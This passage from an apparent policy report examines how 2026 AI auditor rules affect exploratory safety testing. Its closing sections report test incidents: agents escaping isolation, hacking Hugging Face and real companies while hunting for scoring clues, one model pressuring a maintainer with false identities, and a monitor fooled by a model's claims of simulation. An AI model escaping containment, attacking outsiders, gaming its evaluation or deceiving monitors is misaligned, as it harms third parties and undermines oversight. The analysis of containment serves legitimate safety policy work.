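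Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable before its launch, but Conner points out that nobody outside the process knows whether the framework allows companies to share models with other governments. If it doesn't, American developers would lose one of their most experienced outside testers, and the institute would lose early access to their models.

Anthropic promised US government testers earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, along with computing power and staff to work with them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extremely strong. Ball wrote that officials had dismissed the center's new head within days and that its staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the spring.

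Other researchers may not learn what these testers find. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. If the pause lasts, government testers could invent better methods that no one outside government can check or use. This is probably the clearest loss to exploratory research so far, and it comes more from secrecy than from release delays.

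In the month before the launch, Anthropic also moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on Fable's safeguards. This was before the export controls, when the company was already working closely with the government on the order, so the government's interest may have been only one of its reasons. Anthropic hasn't said which teams lost people. If some came from open-ended research, this would be an example of managers moving effort from exploration to the tests that approval depends on.

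After the controls ended, Anthropic opened a programme through which security researchers can report ways round Fable's safeguards. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of these bypasses. The proposed scale would rate each technique by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how hard it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two criteria. If such a scale had already been published, officials could have had a reason to leave Fable on the market, or could have explained clearly to Anthropic why they didn't.

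The affair could also discourage outside testing. A report from a partner's researchers led within days to the loss of a product with hundreds of millions of users. A cautious developer might respond by admitting fewer testers or by controlling more strictly with whom they can share findings. Anthropic instead invited more reports, but it was under close public scrutiny, and other companies may respond differently.

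### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses both, and a committee of independent directors makes sure the company fixes any problems. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

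The Accord differs from the summer's decisions in almost every way that matters to an evaluator. Its text is public, the government doesn't approve individual releases, and companies choose their own auditors. Auditors need no government licence, which the Cato Institute, a group that generally favours light regulation, welcomes. An evaluator with an untried method has to convince only one company and has no licence to lose if the method fails. The Accord also doesn't prescribe any tests that could become outdated.

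The same freedom lets a company choose an auditor that is unlikely to find much. The Accord sets no qualifications for auditors and no standard of independence, and companies don't have to publish the results. If an auditor used a new method and found a failure that another auditor had missed, researchers elsewhere might never hear of it. Auditors also check whether a company's controls work as intended, which is a narrower task than searching for unknown failures. An ISO 9000 registrar does similar work, but the controls here must cover the possibility that a model will hack into systems in ways nobody intended, and an auditor could hardly test for that without some open-ended work.

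At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Four weeks is a short time to find an auditor, which favours firms that the companies already know. The auditors will also start a month before the standards are due, and could spend that month suggesting better tests or waiting to learn what to check.

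The Cato Institute notes that the Accord doesn't define the government's own powers. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that broke its public promises. The text also doesn't rule out another use of export controls, so a company could pass its audit and still receive a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

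## Licensed and registered AI auditors in California and in Congress

Auditors need no government licence to work under the White House Accord, but from 2029 California will require them to register before carrying out certain audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that requirement, AB 1405, in September 2026, along with SB 813, which lets auditors apply for a state credential as an independent verification organisation (IVO). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license IVOs nationally and require the largest developers to hire one. California's rules will probably leave most exploratory testing alone. The federal bill could affect such testing more, because applicants would have to submit their methods for approval and could lose their licence if those methods became obsolete.

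### California's two tiers

From 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors will pay an annual fee, and the agency can remove them from the register for breaking the rules. Registration will therefore work somewhat like a licence, although the law doesn't seem to require the agency to test an auditor's skill first.

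According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, AB 1405 requires auditors to submit business details, any certifications, and a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, such as ISO's. California's agency may investigate alleged violations, which is a lighter form of control than an ISO 9000 registrar's checks. Auditors must tell the agency within 90 days if their published details change, but they don't need its permission. The bill is unlikely to slow the adoption of new methods much.

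SB 813 creates the voluntary tier. To become an IVO, an auditor must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and submit its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must regularly revise its criteria as technology changes, and must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. This would give researchers a place to propose better tests. But the agency must also align its criteria, where practicable, with existing professional audit standards, which describe established practice.

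Neither law requires a company to hire an IVO or have any audit. Illinois does require audits, under its own frontier AI law, SB 315. In California, companies may want an audit mainly for protection in court. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI model, an audit done "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter" counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. A developer that wants this protection has more reason to pay for an audit that follows a recognised standard than for an untried method that might find more.

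The laws gave the agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs and until January 2029 to open the registry. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, brought these deadlines forward to 1 May and 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029. The agency now has less than eight months from the order to decide what makes an AI evaluator competent. BSA, a trade association for software companies, had already called state designation premature, arguing that auditing methods are still developing and that officials might favour particular methods or benchmarks too early. BSA has an interest in delay because some of its members would be audited, but Anderljung and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to regulation, similarly warned about ossification.

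The order could also make the voluntary tier more important. Newsom asked for advice by 16 November on whether the state should require large frontier developers to host IVOs in their laboratories, and whether IVOs should verify developers' safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for frontier models. If California adopted these ideas, an evaluator without the designation could still do research but could not do the work that developers were required to buy. One of the proposals would let an IVO decide which standards were adequate for checking a framework, leaving it considerable freedom over methods.

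### Does exploratory testing count as an audit?

AB 1405 restricts only covered audits, so its effect on exploratory research depends on how that term is defined. A covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has put in place for an AI model and needs in order to comply with state law. The main state law for frontier developers is SB 53, which requires large ones to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The table applies the definition to four kinds of work. The answers are inferences, and the agency or a court could read the law differently.

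| Work | Covered audit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A university searches a published model for failures on its own initiative | Almost certainly not | It isn't working for a client or checking a company's controls |
| A developer hires a team to look for hidden objectives in a new model | Probably not | The team examines the model and not the company's controls |
| A developer hires a team to attack a safeguard described in its safety framework | Possibly | The developer may need the safeguard to comply with SB 53 |
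| A developer hires a firm to check that it followed its framework | Yes | The firm assesses controls that state law requires |

Earlier drafts would have covered different audits. In 2025, AB 1405 covered only audits that a state law required, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. A later draft of SB 813 covered any audit of whether a model complied with state law, and also assessments under an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Those assessments might well have included tests for dangerous abilities. The final version drops them and focuses on company controls.

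SB 813 began closer to approval regulation. In the 2025 version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, state-designated private bodies would have certified that developers took heightened care, and would have decertified models that didn't meet their requirements. Developers would have had a reason to avoid experiments that might get a model decertified. The law that passed regulates auditors rather than models.

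Exploratory research is most likely to become a covered audit when it tests safeguards. A team might start with an open-ended search, find that a safeguard doesn't work, and advise the developer on how to fix its controls, at which point it could be doing a covered audit. Cautious evaluators may register in case this happens, and the fee and paperwork probably won't deter many of them.

The independence rules could matter more. A registered auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work, and may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client company within the previous 12 months. Safety researchers often build the things they test. If a small team invented a monitoring tool and a developer adopted it in its framework, the team could not audit that part of the framework. The rule is sensible because people tend to overlook their own mistakes, but in a field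 with few experts it may exclude those who understand a new method best.

### What an IVO would promise under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is not yet law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought it could become part of a larger bill ready for a floor vote in December.

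The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license IVOs. A developer would have to hire an IVO if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is broadly the risk that the model materially contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

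To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan that names its benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods and explains how the applicant would keep them up to date. Most of the bill's effect on exploration would come through this plan.

The requirement to name methods favours existing tests, because an applicant can't describe a test it hasn't invented. But the applicant must also explain how it would update its methods, which favours new tests. One applicant might promise to replace any test on which the best model scored above 90%, and to choose the replacement through its own trials. Another might promise to ask officials before each change. Both plans could satisfy the clause, but the first would give the IVO much more freedom.

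Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that "every element" of the plan was adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assessed were acceptably safe. This is probably the bill's most restrictive clause for new methods. Even AuditBench's best tool often missed the hidden behaviour, so officials could hardly find that it, or any other single test for hidden objectives, was adequate to ensure safety. Applicants would leave out experimental tests if officials judged each element by itself. But if officials judged what each element added to the whole plan, an applicant could include established tests and reserve, for example, a third of its staff's time for open-ended searches.

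The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on any of several grounds, including a failure to follow its plan that materially impaired its work. An IVO that replaced a weak test with a stronger one would have a good defence, because the change would have improved its work, but it would have to convince officials of this afterwards. The bill sets out no procedure for amending a plan. The regulations could add one, and a quick procedure would remove much of the risk.

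Another ground is that new technology had made the IVO's methods obsolete. This clause encourages exploration, since an IVO that never looked for new methods would eventually lose its licence. The clause is unusual among the cases so far. ISO 9000 registrars did not withdraw a certificate because a firm's technology was out of date, and toxicologists complained that standard chemical tests relied on methods from the 1950s. But replacing obsolete tests could be expensive for small IVOs, while larger competitors could more easily afford it.

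An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure happened because the developer didn't carry out that remedy.

This rule weakens any incentive laboratories and auditors may have to keep using accepted methods. Under the FRONTIER Act, using the accepted test would be no defence. In the earlier invented example, an IVO would therefore do better with the new test, which missed half as many dangerous models. It would also have a strong reason to look for failures nobody had asked about, since finding and reporting them could save its licence.

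The rule depends on someone discovering the failure. Catastrophes should be rare, and an inadequate safeguard might never face a serious attack. The Under Secretary could order a repeat assessment, but an IVO that ran the same tests as the first would probably miss the same problem. Officials would learn more from an IVO that used different methods, and choosing one would also reward IVOs for having such methods.

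Several other clauses have effects that are easier to describe.

| Clause | Likely effect on new methods |
|---|---|
| Developers must give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems | Encourages them, since many tools need a model's internal data |
| Officials set minimum requirements for assessments, based partly on best practice | Discourages them if the requirements use up most of an IVO's time |
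| Each report describes the methods used, and the developer publishes a redacted copy | Encourages them if enough detail survives for others to learn from |
| The IVO must report within seven days if it determines that an earlier finding no longer holds | Rewards continued searching between regular reports |
| The IVO's lead assessor certifies that the report followed the regulations | Favours methods that the regulations clearly allow |

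The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct killed or seriously injured somebody. An IVO could try an unfamiliar method without fear that a jury would later call it reckless. But the protection could also make it less careful. Rogers found that some medical devices became safer after their makers lost a legal defence, and attributed this largely to the threat of lawsuits. IVOs would have little to fear except losing their licence. The bill also rules out a finding of wilful misconduct if an IVO followed its legal duties and the Under Secretary's guidelines and recommendations, so the cautious choice would be to use the methods officials recommend.

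### Room for experiments in the bill's definitions

Under the bill, giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A developer could therefore share an unreleased model with a university group without first publishing the transparency report that deployment requires. The group would not need a licence either, unless it was doing part of an IVO's official assessment.

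The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior", so a safety team could train a model to deceive, as in AuditBench, without having to report each time it succeeds.

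The exclusion fits planned experiments better than open-ended ones. Suppose researchers are testing how well a model manages a long programming task, and the model unexpectedly disables its monitoring software. They did not design the test to produce deception, so the developer may have to report the incident. Regulators would want to know about it, and the reports are confidential. But the duty applies to the most surprising findings, and failing to report one could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. To avoid that risk, the developer's lawyers might ask researchers to describe every open-ended study as an attempt to provoke deception.

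The bill has no exclusion for evaluations in two other kinds of incident, loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights. It also doesn't define loss of control, so if a model broke out of a test environment built to see whether it could, the developer would have to decide whether that counted. A short definition could settle this, for example by excluding escapes that stayed within a second, outer barrier.

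Emergency orders could interrupt experiments more abruptly. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would normally cover versions that researchers had retrained. The Secretary could also limit the order to particular people or purposes, which would make it possible to stop a product while safety teams continued to study the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an initial, provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the developer could ask for a quick hearing. Anthropic had neither protection when it received the letter about Fable in June.

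According to the same summary, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, including audits and incident reports. It targets laws like SB 53. California's two new laws might remain in force because they mainly regulate auditors. But AB 1405 covers audits of controls that state law requires, so without SB 53 it would cover much less at frontier developers.

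### Could the tests outlast the licensing process?

Officials would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue the rules for IVOs. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the rules would be due by 30 June. Suppose an evaluator applied the next day and received the first licence at the start of October. Each of the largest developers would then have a year to hire an IVO, and the IVO would have up to six months to deliver its first report. If everyone used all the time available, that report would arrive around the start of April 2029, when the tests named in the application would be at least 21 months old.

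Three well-known AI tests did not stay useful that long. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in August 2024. In February 2026 it announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct answers.

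FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, stopped being a useful test in a different way. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch had published a corrected version only in June, after finding errors across the wider FrontierMath collection.

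METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It published an updated set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* on 29 January 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats results above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had reached at least 16 hours.

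| Test | Introduced | Reached its limit | Time between | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months | Leaked problems and faulty scoring |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months | Models solved nearly everything |
| METR's updated tasks | January 2026 | May 2026 | Just over 3 months | Too few long tasks to measure the best model |

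All three would have reached their limits between the application and the first report in the example. METR's tasks would have reached theirs even between two consecutive six-monthly reports. An IVO that ran only the tests in its original application could therefore follow its plan and learn very little about the newest models.

The example's three months for granting a licence is a guess, and its other times are the longest the bill allows. Developers could hire an IVO sooner, and an IVO could report more often than every six months. The three tests are famous partly because they stopped being useful, so they don't show how long a typical test stays useful. AuditBench's investigator was far from perfect with every tool, and nothing suggests that hidden behaviours will soon become easy to find.

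They are also capability tests, which are only part of a risk assessment. An IVO would also have to consider whether a developer protects its model from theft, whether its safeguards stop misuse and whether managers act on warnings. It can check many of these things by reading records and interviewing staff, and those checks should stay useful longer than a set of mathematics problems. A model may do extremely well on a hacking test and still be safe to release because its safeguards are strong, or do badly and be dangerous in a way the test doesn't measure.

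Capability tests remain important because the bill requires developers to set risk thresholds and check whether a model has crossed them. A low score on a hard test is some evidence that a model is below a threshold. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, the test can no longer show this, and the IVO needs a harder test or better evidence about safeguards, both of which require exploratory work.

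The clause on obsolete methods therefore seems necessary, but officials could apply it badly. If they revoked a licence as soon as one benchmark stopped being informative, no IVO would want to rely on anything new. Under a more reasonable reading, officials would check whether the IVO noticed the problem and replaced the test within a few months. The bill allows expert panels to advise on revoking licences, and their members would probably know before officials did which tests were no longer informative.

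### Who could get a licence?

Applicants would have to demonstrate their "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", disclose their funding and examine the ties of their staff and leaders. The regulations would determine how strict these requirements were. Many people who understand frontier models learned about them by working for a developer, and some outside researchers depend on developers for grants or computing power. A very strict rule would therefore exclude much of the existing expertise, but a loose one could let people assess a developer they have close ties to.

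The developer would also choose the IVO, which makes complete independence from the industry unlikely. The bill forbids payments that depend on the result of the separate yearly audit, which somewhat smaller developers would also need, but it leaves the equivalent rule for IVOs to the regulations. It doesn't stop a developer from replacing an IVO that searches too thoroughly, though the regulations could require the developer to explain the change.

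Small research groups could take part as subcontractors without their own licence, which is probably the easiest way for exploratory researchers to enter the system. For example, an IVO might handle the interviews and records and pay a university team to search the model for hidden objectives. But the IVO would have to name its proposed subcontractors and their qualifications in its plan, and each subcontractor would have to meet the same rules on staff, conflicts of interest and confidentiality for its part of the work. The IVO would also remain responsible for the result and could lose its licence if a subcontractor's unusual method failed, so it might prefer a team that used familiar methods.

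Newcomers could also enter the field through the yearly audit. The auditor does not need a licence, but must have demonstrated competence and experience working with people who understand frontier AI safety. The auditor must follow "generally accepted" auditing approaches and checks whether the developer kept to its own framework. A newcomer could therefore earn money and a reputation from audits, but would have few chances to try new tests.

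California may make it easiest for accountants to enter AI auditing. Licensed accountants and accounting firms that meet certain conditions are exempt from some of AB 1405's rules on reporting and independence, because a state board already regulates them. They have experience checking controls and keeping records, but few of them have looked for hidden objectives in a language model. If they dominate the market, audits may be reliable but not very inventive.

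### Would competition keep methods fresh?

Fathom, a non-profit that developed and promoted the idea of independent verification, thinks competition would solve the problem of ageing tests. Fathom (2026) praised the FRONTIER Act because it would license competing organisations rather than write one testing method into law. Those organisations could improve their methods, and could lose their licences if their work failed in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also expects competition among verifiers to keep methods fresh. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a related case for audits by private companies and non-profits, partly so that society doesn't rely entirely on governments for expertise and agility.

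The bill's text supports Fathom's point about methods, because two IVOs could receive licences for quite different plans. If one discovered a better test, the other would risk falling behind. March's model of competition also supports having several independent teams rather than one.

But IVOs would compete for developers' business, and developers may not want the most thorough test. The threat of losing their licence is supposed to stop IVOs from weakening their assessments to win clients. It will work only if officials discover bad assessments often enough, which is doubtful when catastrophes are rare and most of the evidence is confidential.

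The market could also be very small. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says the bill is aimed at a "handful" of companies. If six developers were large enough to need an IVO, together they would need at least 12 regular reports a year. If three IVOs shared this work equally, each would have two clients and could lose half its assessment income by offending one. Ten IVOs would offer more variety, but at least four would have no client at any given time unless a developer hired more than one.

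Barriers to entry could reduce the number further. An applicant would have to prepare a detailed plan, prove its independence, protect extremely valuable secrets and keep replacing its tests, all before it could be sure of a client. As with medical devices, a complicated application would probably deter newcomers more than established firms. A few large IVOs might also hire from the same small group of experts and copy whichever plan officials approved first, which would make their methods uniform even if no law required it.

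The number of evaluators who could do this work today is uncertain. There is no official count because California's registry and the federal licences don't exist yet, but the available signs suggest a shortage. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. The European Code of Practice already makes allowances for developers that can't find a suitable evaluator. Under the FRONTIER Act, the period for hiring an IVO would not begin until officials had licensed one with the capacity to accept a client.

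That last rule sensibly avoids stopping developers because of a shortage of IVOs, but the time limit would start for all of them as soon as one IVO was available. The first to qualify could have every large developer as a potential customer within a year and no competitor to push it to update its methods. Congress could instead wait until several IVOs with different methods had licences, although that would delay the assessments.

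The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs had licences, how much work they could accept and what prevented other organisations from entering the market. These figures would help to test the claim about the number of IVOs, but they would not show whether IVOs kept updating their methods. Researchers could check that by comparing the IVOs' published reports. If competition worked as Fathom expects, the reports would show IVOs using different tests and adopting good new ones from each other. This comparison would be possible only if developers left the descriptions of methods unredacted, and the bill lets them redact trade secrets and anything that would expose how they prevent risks.

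## Safety tests that harmed outsiders in 2026

The laws and bills on AI auditors deal mainly with whether an evaluator is competent and independent. Accidents in the summer of 2026 showed that a test can also harm outsiders. During tests of their hacking abilities, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems, and a model that the British government was testing tried to trick real programmers. These accidents are the best argument for regulating safety research directly, but most of them happened in routine tests, and rules on how evaluators contain a test would probably have helped more than rules on what they may study.

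### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents (copies of a model that each worked on one problem) from the internet and each other. The agents found flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, and used the service to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and copied private test material to a public page. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

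Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report.

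They concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. Many had been given problems they could not solve legitimately. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed. The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

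Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face contained the attack, told law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI made the connection to the attack the next day.

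OpenAI used software to monitor models' written reasoning during much of its training, but not during this test. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This may be an overestimate, because OpenAI improved the monitor after studying the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff had also missed earlier signs. In late May, a team saw an agent exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related failure in early July did not grasp how serious it was, and testing resumed.

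### One testing firm and four developers

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Anthropic found in the records of 141,006 runs. Anthropic had tested models in an environment built by Irregular, a firm that specialises in such tests. Each model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

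In the first case, the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In the second, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. Its stopping may have been luck, since the model usually continued when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same record.

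Nobody at the first two affected organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Anthropic's own search also missed a case, which it found in August while collecting records for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January, again in an environment Irregular had built. After finding this case, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious as these four.

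Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target (OpenAI, 2026). A week later, Meta confirmed a similar case. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error, and Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access. An unnamed source cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the hacked company's internal systems. Irregular probably found the case in its audit, since it had already reported related incidents at other laboratories.

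Google's case became public last. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes a news report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, during a test that Irregular ran. Google confirmed this months later, so the hacks either went unnoticed at the time or were not made public.

### The British government's tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the models it was testing internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in late July, in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models, so it let them download tools and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

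In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that the models had caused real-world harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour.

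AISI identified 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, which makes the apparently large difference between the models harder to interpret.

Internet access had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, and AISI admits it didn't reconsider that risk quickly enough as models improved. AISI had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch this test as it ran. Some instructions wrongly implied that the problem had no legitimate solution. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the models were allowed to attack and some systems they were not, but didn't explain how the models could use the internet.

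### Would a licence have prevented the accidents?

OpenAI, Irregular and AISI would probably all have qualified for a licence. OpenAI is one of the largest developers, Irregular worked for four of them, and AISI is a government body with its own guidelines on containing tests. A licence based only on expertise and reputation would have allowed all these tests. California's registration of auditors probably would not have applied to them.

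A licence could have helped more through the duties attached to it. An inspector who tried to reach the internet from inside Irregular's environment might have found the fault in minutes. Inspecting OpenAI's environment would have revealed less, because the agents there used flaws nobody knew about.

A duty to report accidents could also have warned other laboratories sooner. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI had reported in May what its team saw, other laboratories might have checked their tests about two months earlier. But such a duty doesn't help when nobody has noticed the accident, as with Anthropic's case from January.

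Licensing might also have increased the risk that one evaluator's mistakes could affect several developers. Four developers relied on the same firm. If licences were expensive and only a few evaluators obtained them, more tests would depend on each evaluator's set-up. A regulator would then have fewer environments to inspect, but any fault it missed would do more harm.

### Rules on containment and rules on subject matter

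Containment rules set out how evaluators must isolate, monitor and stop a test. Subject-matter rules limit what they may test, for example by banning hacking tests or requiring approval to make a model deceptive. The table covers four containment rules, and its entries are inferences from the companies' and AISI's accounts.

| Containment rule | OpenAI's test | Irregular's tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
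| Check for unintended internet access before each test | Might have missed the unknown flaws | Would probably have prevented the break-ins | No effect, since the access was deliberate |
| Watch the test live and stop it if a model goes too far | Could have stopped the attack early | Could have stopped the attacks early | Could have stopped the attacks early |
| Check that each problem has a legitimate solution | Would have removed the problems behind most of the activity | Might have helped, since some models looked elsewhere when they could not reach their target | Would have corrected some of the runs |
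| Tell the model what is off limits | Uncertain, since some agents recognised that the attack was unauthorised and continued | Might have helped | Might have helped |

Live monitoring is the only one of the four that could have limited all the accidents, though its effectiveness depends on the quality of the monitor. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its own cases. But another Anthropic monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated.

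None of the four rules limits what a researcher may study. A rule that required approval only for unfamiliar research would have missed most of the accidents, because the tests were fairly standard. Anthropic had used similar hacking exercises since February 2025, and AISI described its evaluation as routine, although part of its purpose was to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. The models had changed more than the tests had. Banning hacking tests would have prevented the accidents, but developers would have to release models without knowing how well those models could hack.

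An experiment that Anthropic ran after the accidents shows that research on dangerous behaviour can be strictly contained. To test whether rewarding a model for cheating makes it reckless in other ways, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that it knew models could cheat on, then gave it simulated situations based partly on that summer's accidents. The model tried to break out of its environment and attack other organisations, but a second AI model made up the result of every action, so no attack reached a real computer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that its public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. A rule restricting research by subject could have delayed or banned this experiment, while a rule requiring containment would have added little to what Anthropic was already doing.

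Containment restricts some exploratory work. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated. Researchers therefore can't be sure what either model would do to a real company. They could learn more by testing models on real systems whose owners consented.

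Live monitoring can also end an experiment too early, so that a researcher would learn that a model had started to attack an outsider but not how far it would have gone. One solution is to put a second sealed environment around the first and let the model continue there, though this would cost more.

Small research groups would find these costs hardest to meet, so the rules should depend on the risk. A small deceptive model that can only answer questions can't break into anything, and a university that studies one would need few precautions. The rules for pathogen laboratories also depend on the risk. Risk-based rules for AI would leave most of the research in AuditBench unrestricted, because its models were small and the researchers were looking for hidden behaviour rather than hacking ability.

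### How the accidents interrupted safety testing

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. It soon restarted the internal ones, but for several weeks outside evaluators could not run them on unreleased models. Reuters reported on 31 August that external testing had resumed, so the external pause lasted at most 39 days. That is about twice as long as the government's order kept Fable off the market in June.

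The company also paused its riskier training tasks for unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) links the pause to the same accidents. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some tasks were still waiting for human review and others for an improved monitor.

Irregular paused the tests involved in OpenAI's case. AISI stopped its related tests and temporarily cut its staff's access to the most capable models. OpenAI locked away the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack and delayed its largest training runs. When OpenAI published its report on 26 August, some research was slowly resuming under new controls, while other research still needed security improvements.

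No licensing regime required any of these pauses, so accidents can suppress research too. A containment rule that prevented an accident might save researchers more time than complying with it took, though this is hard to measure. The pauses mainly affected established tests of hacking ability, but researchers who wanted to try new methods on the same models would also have had to wait.

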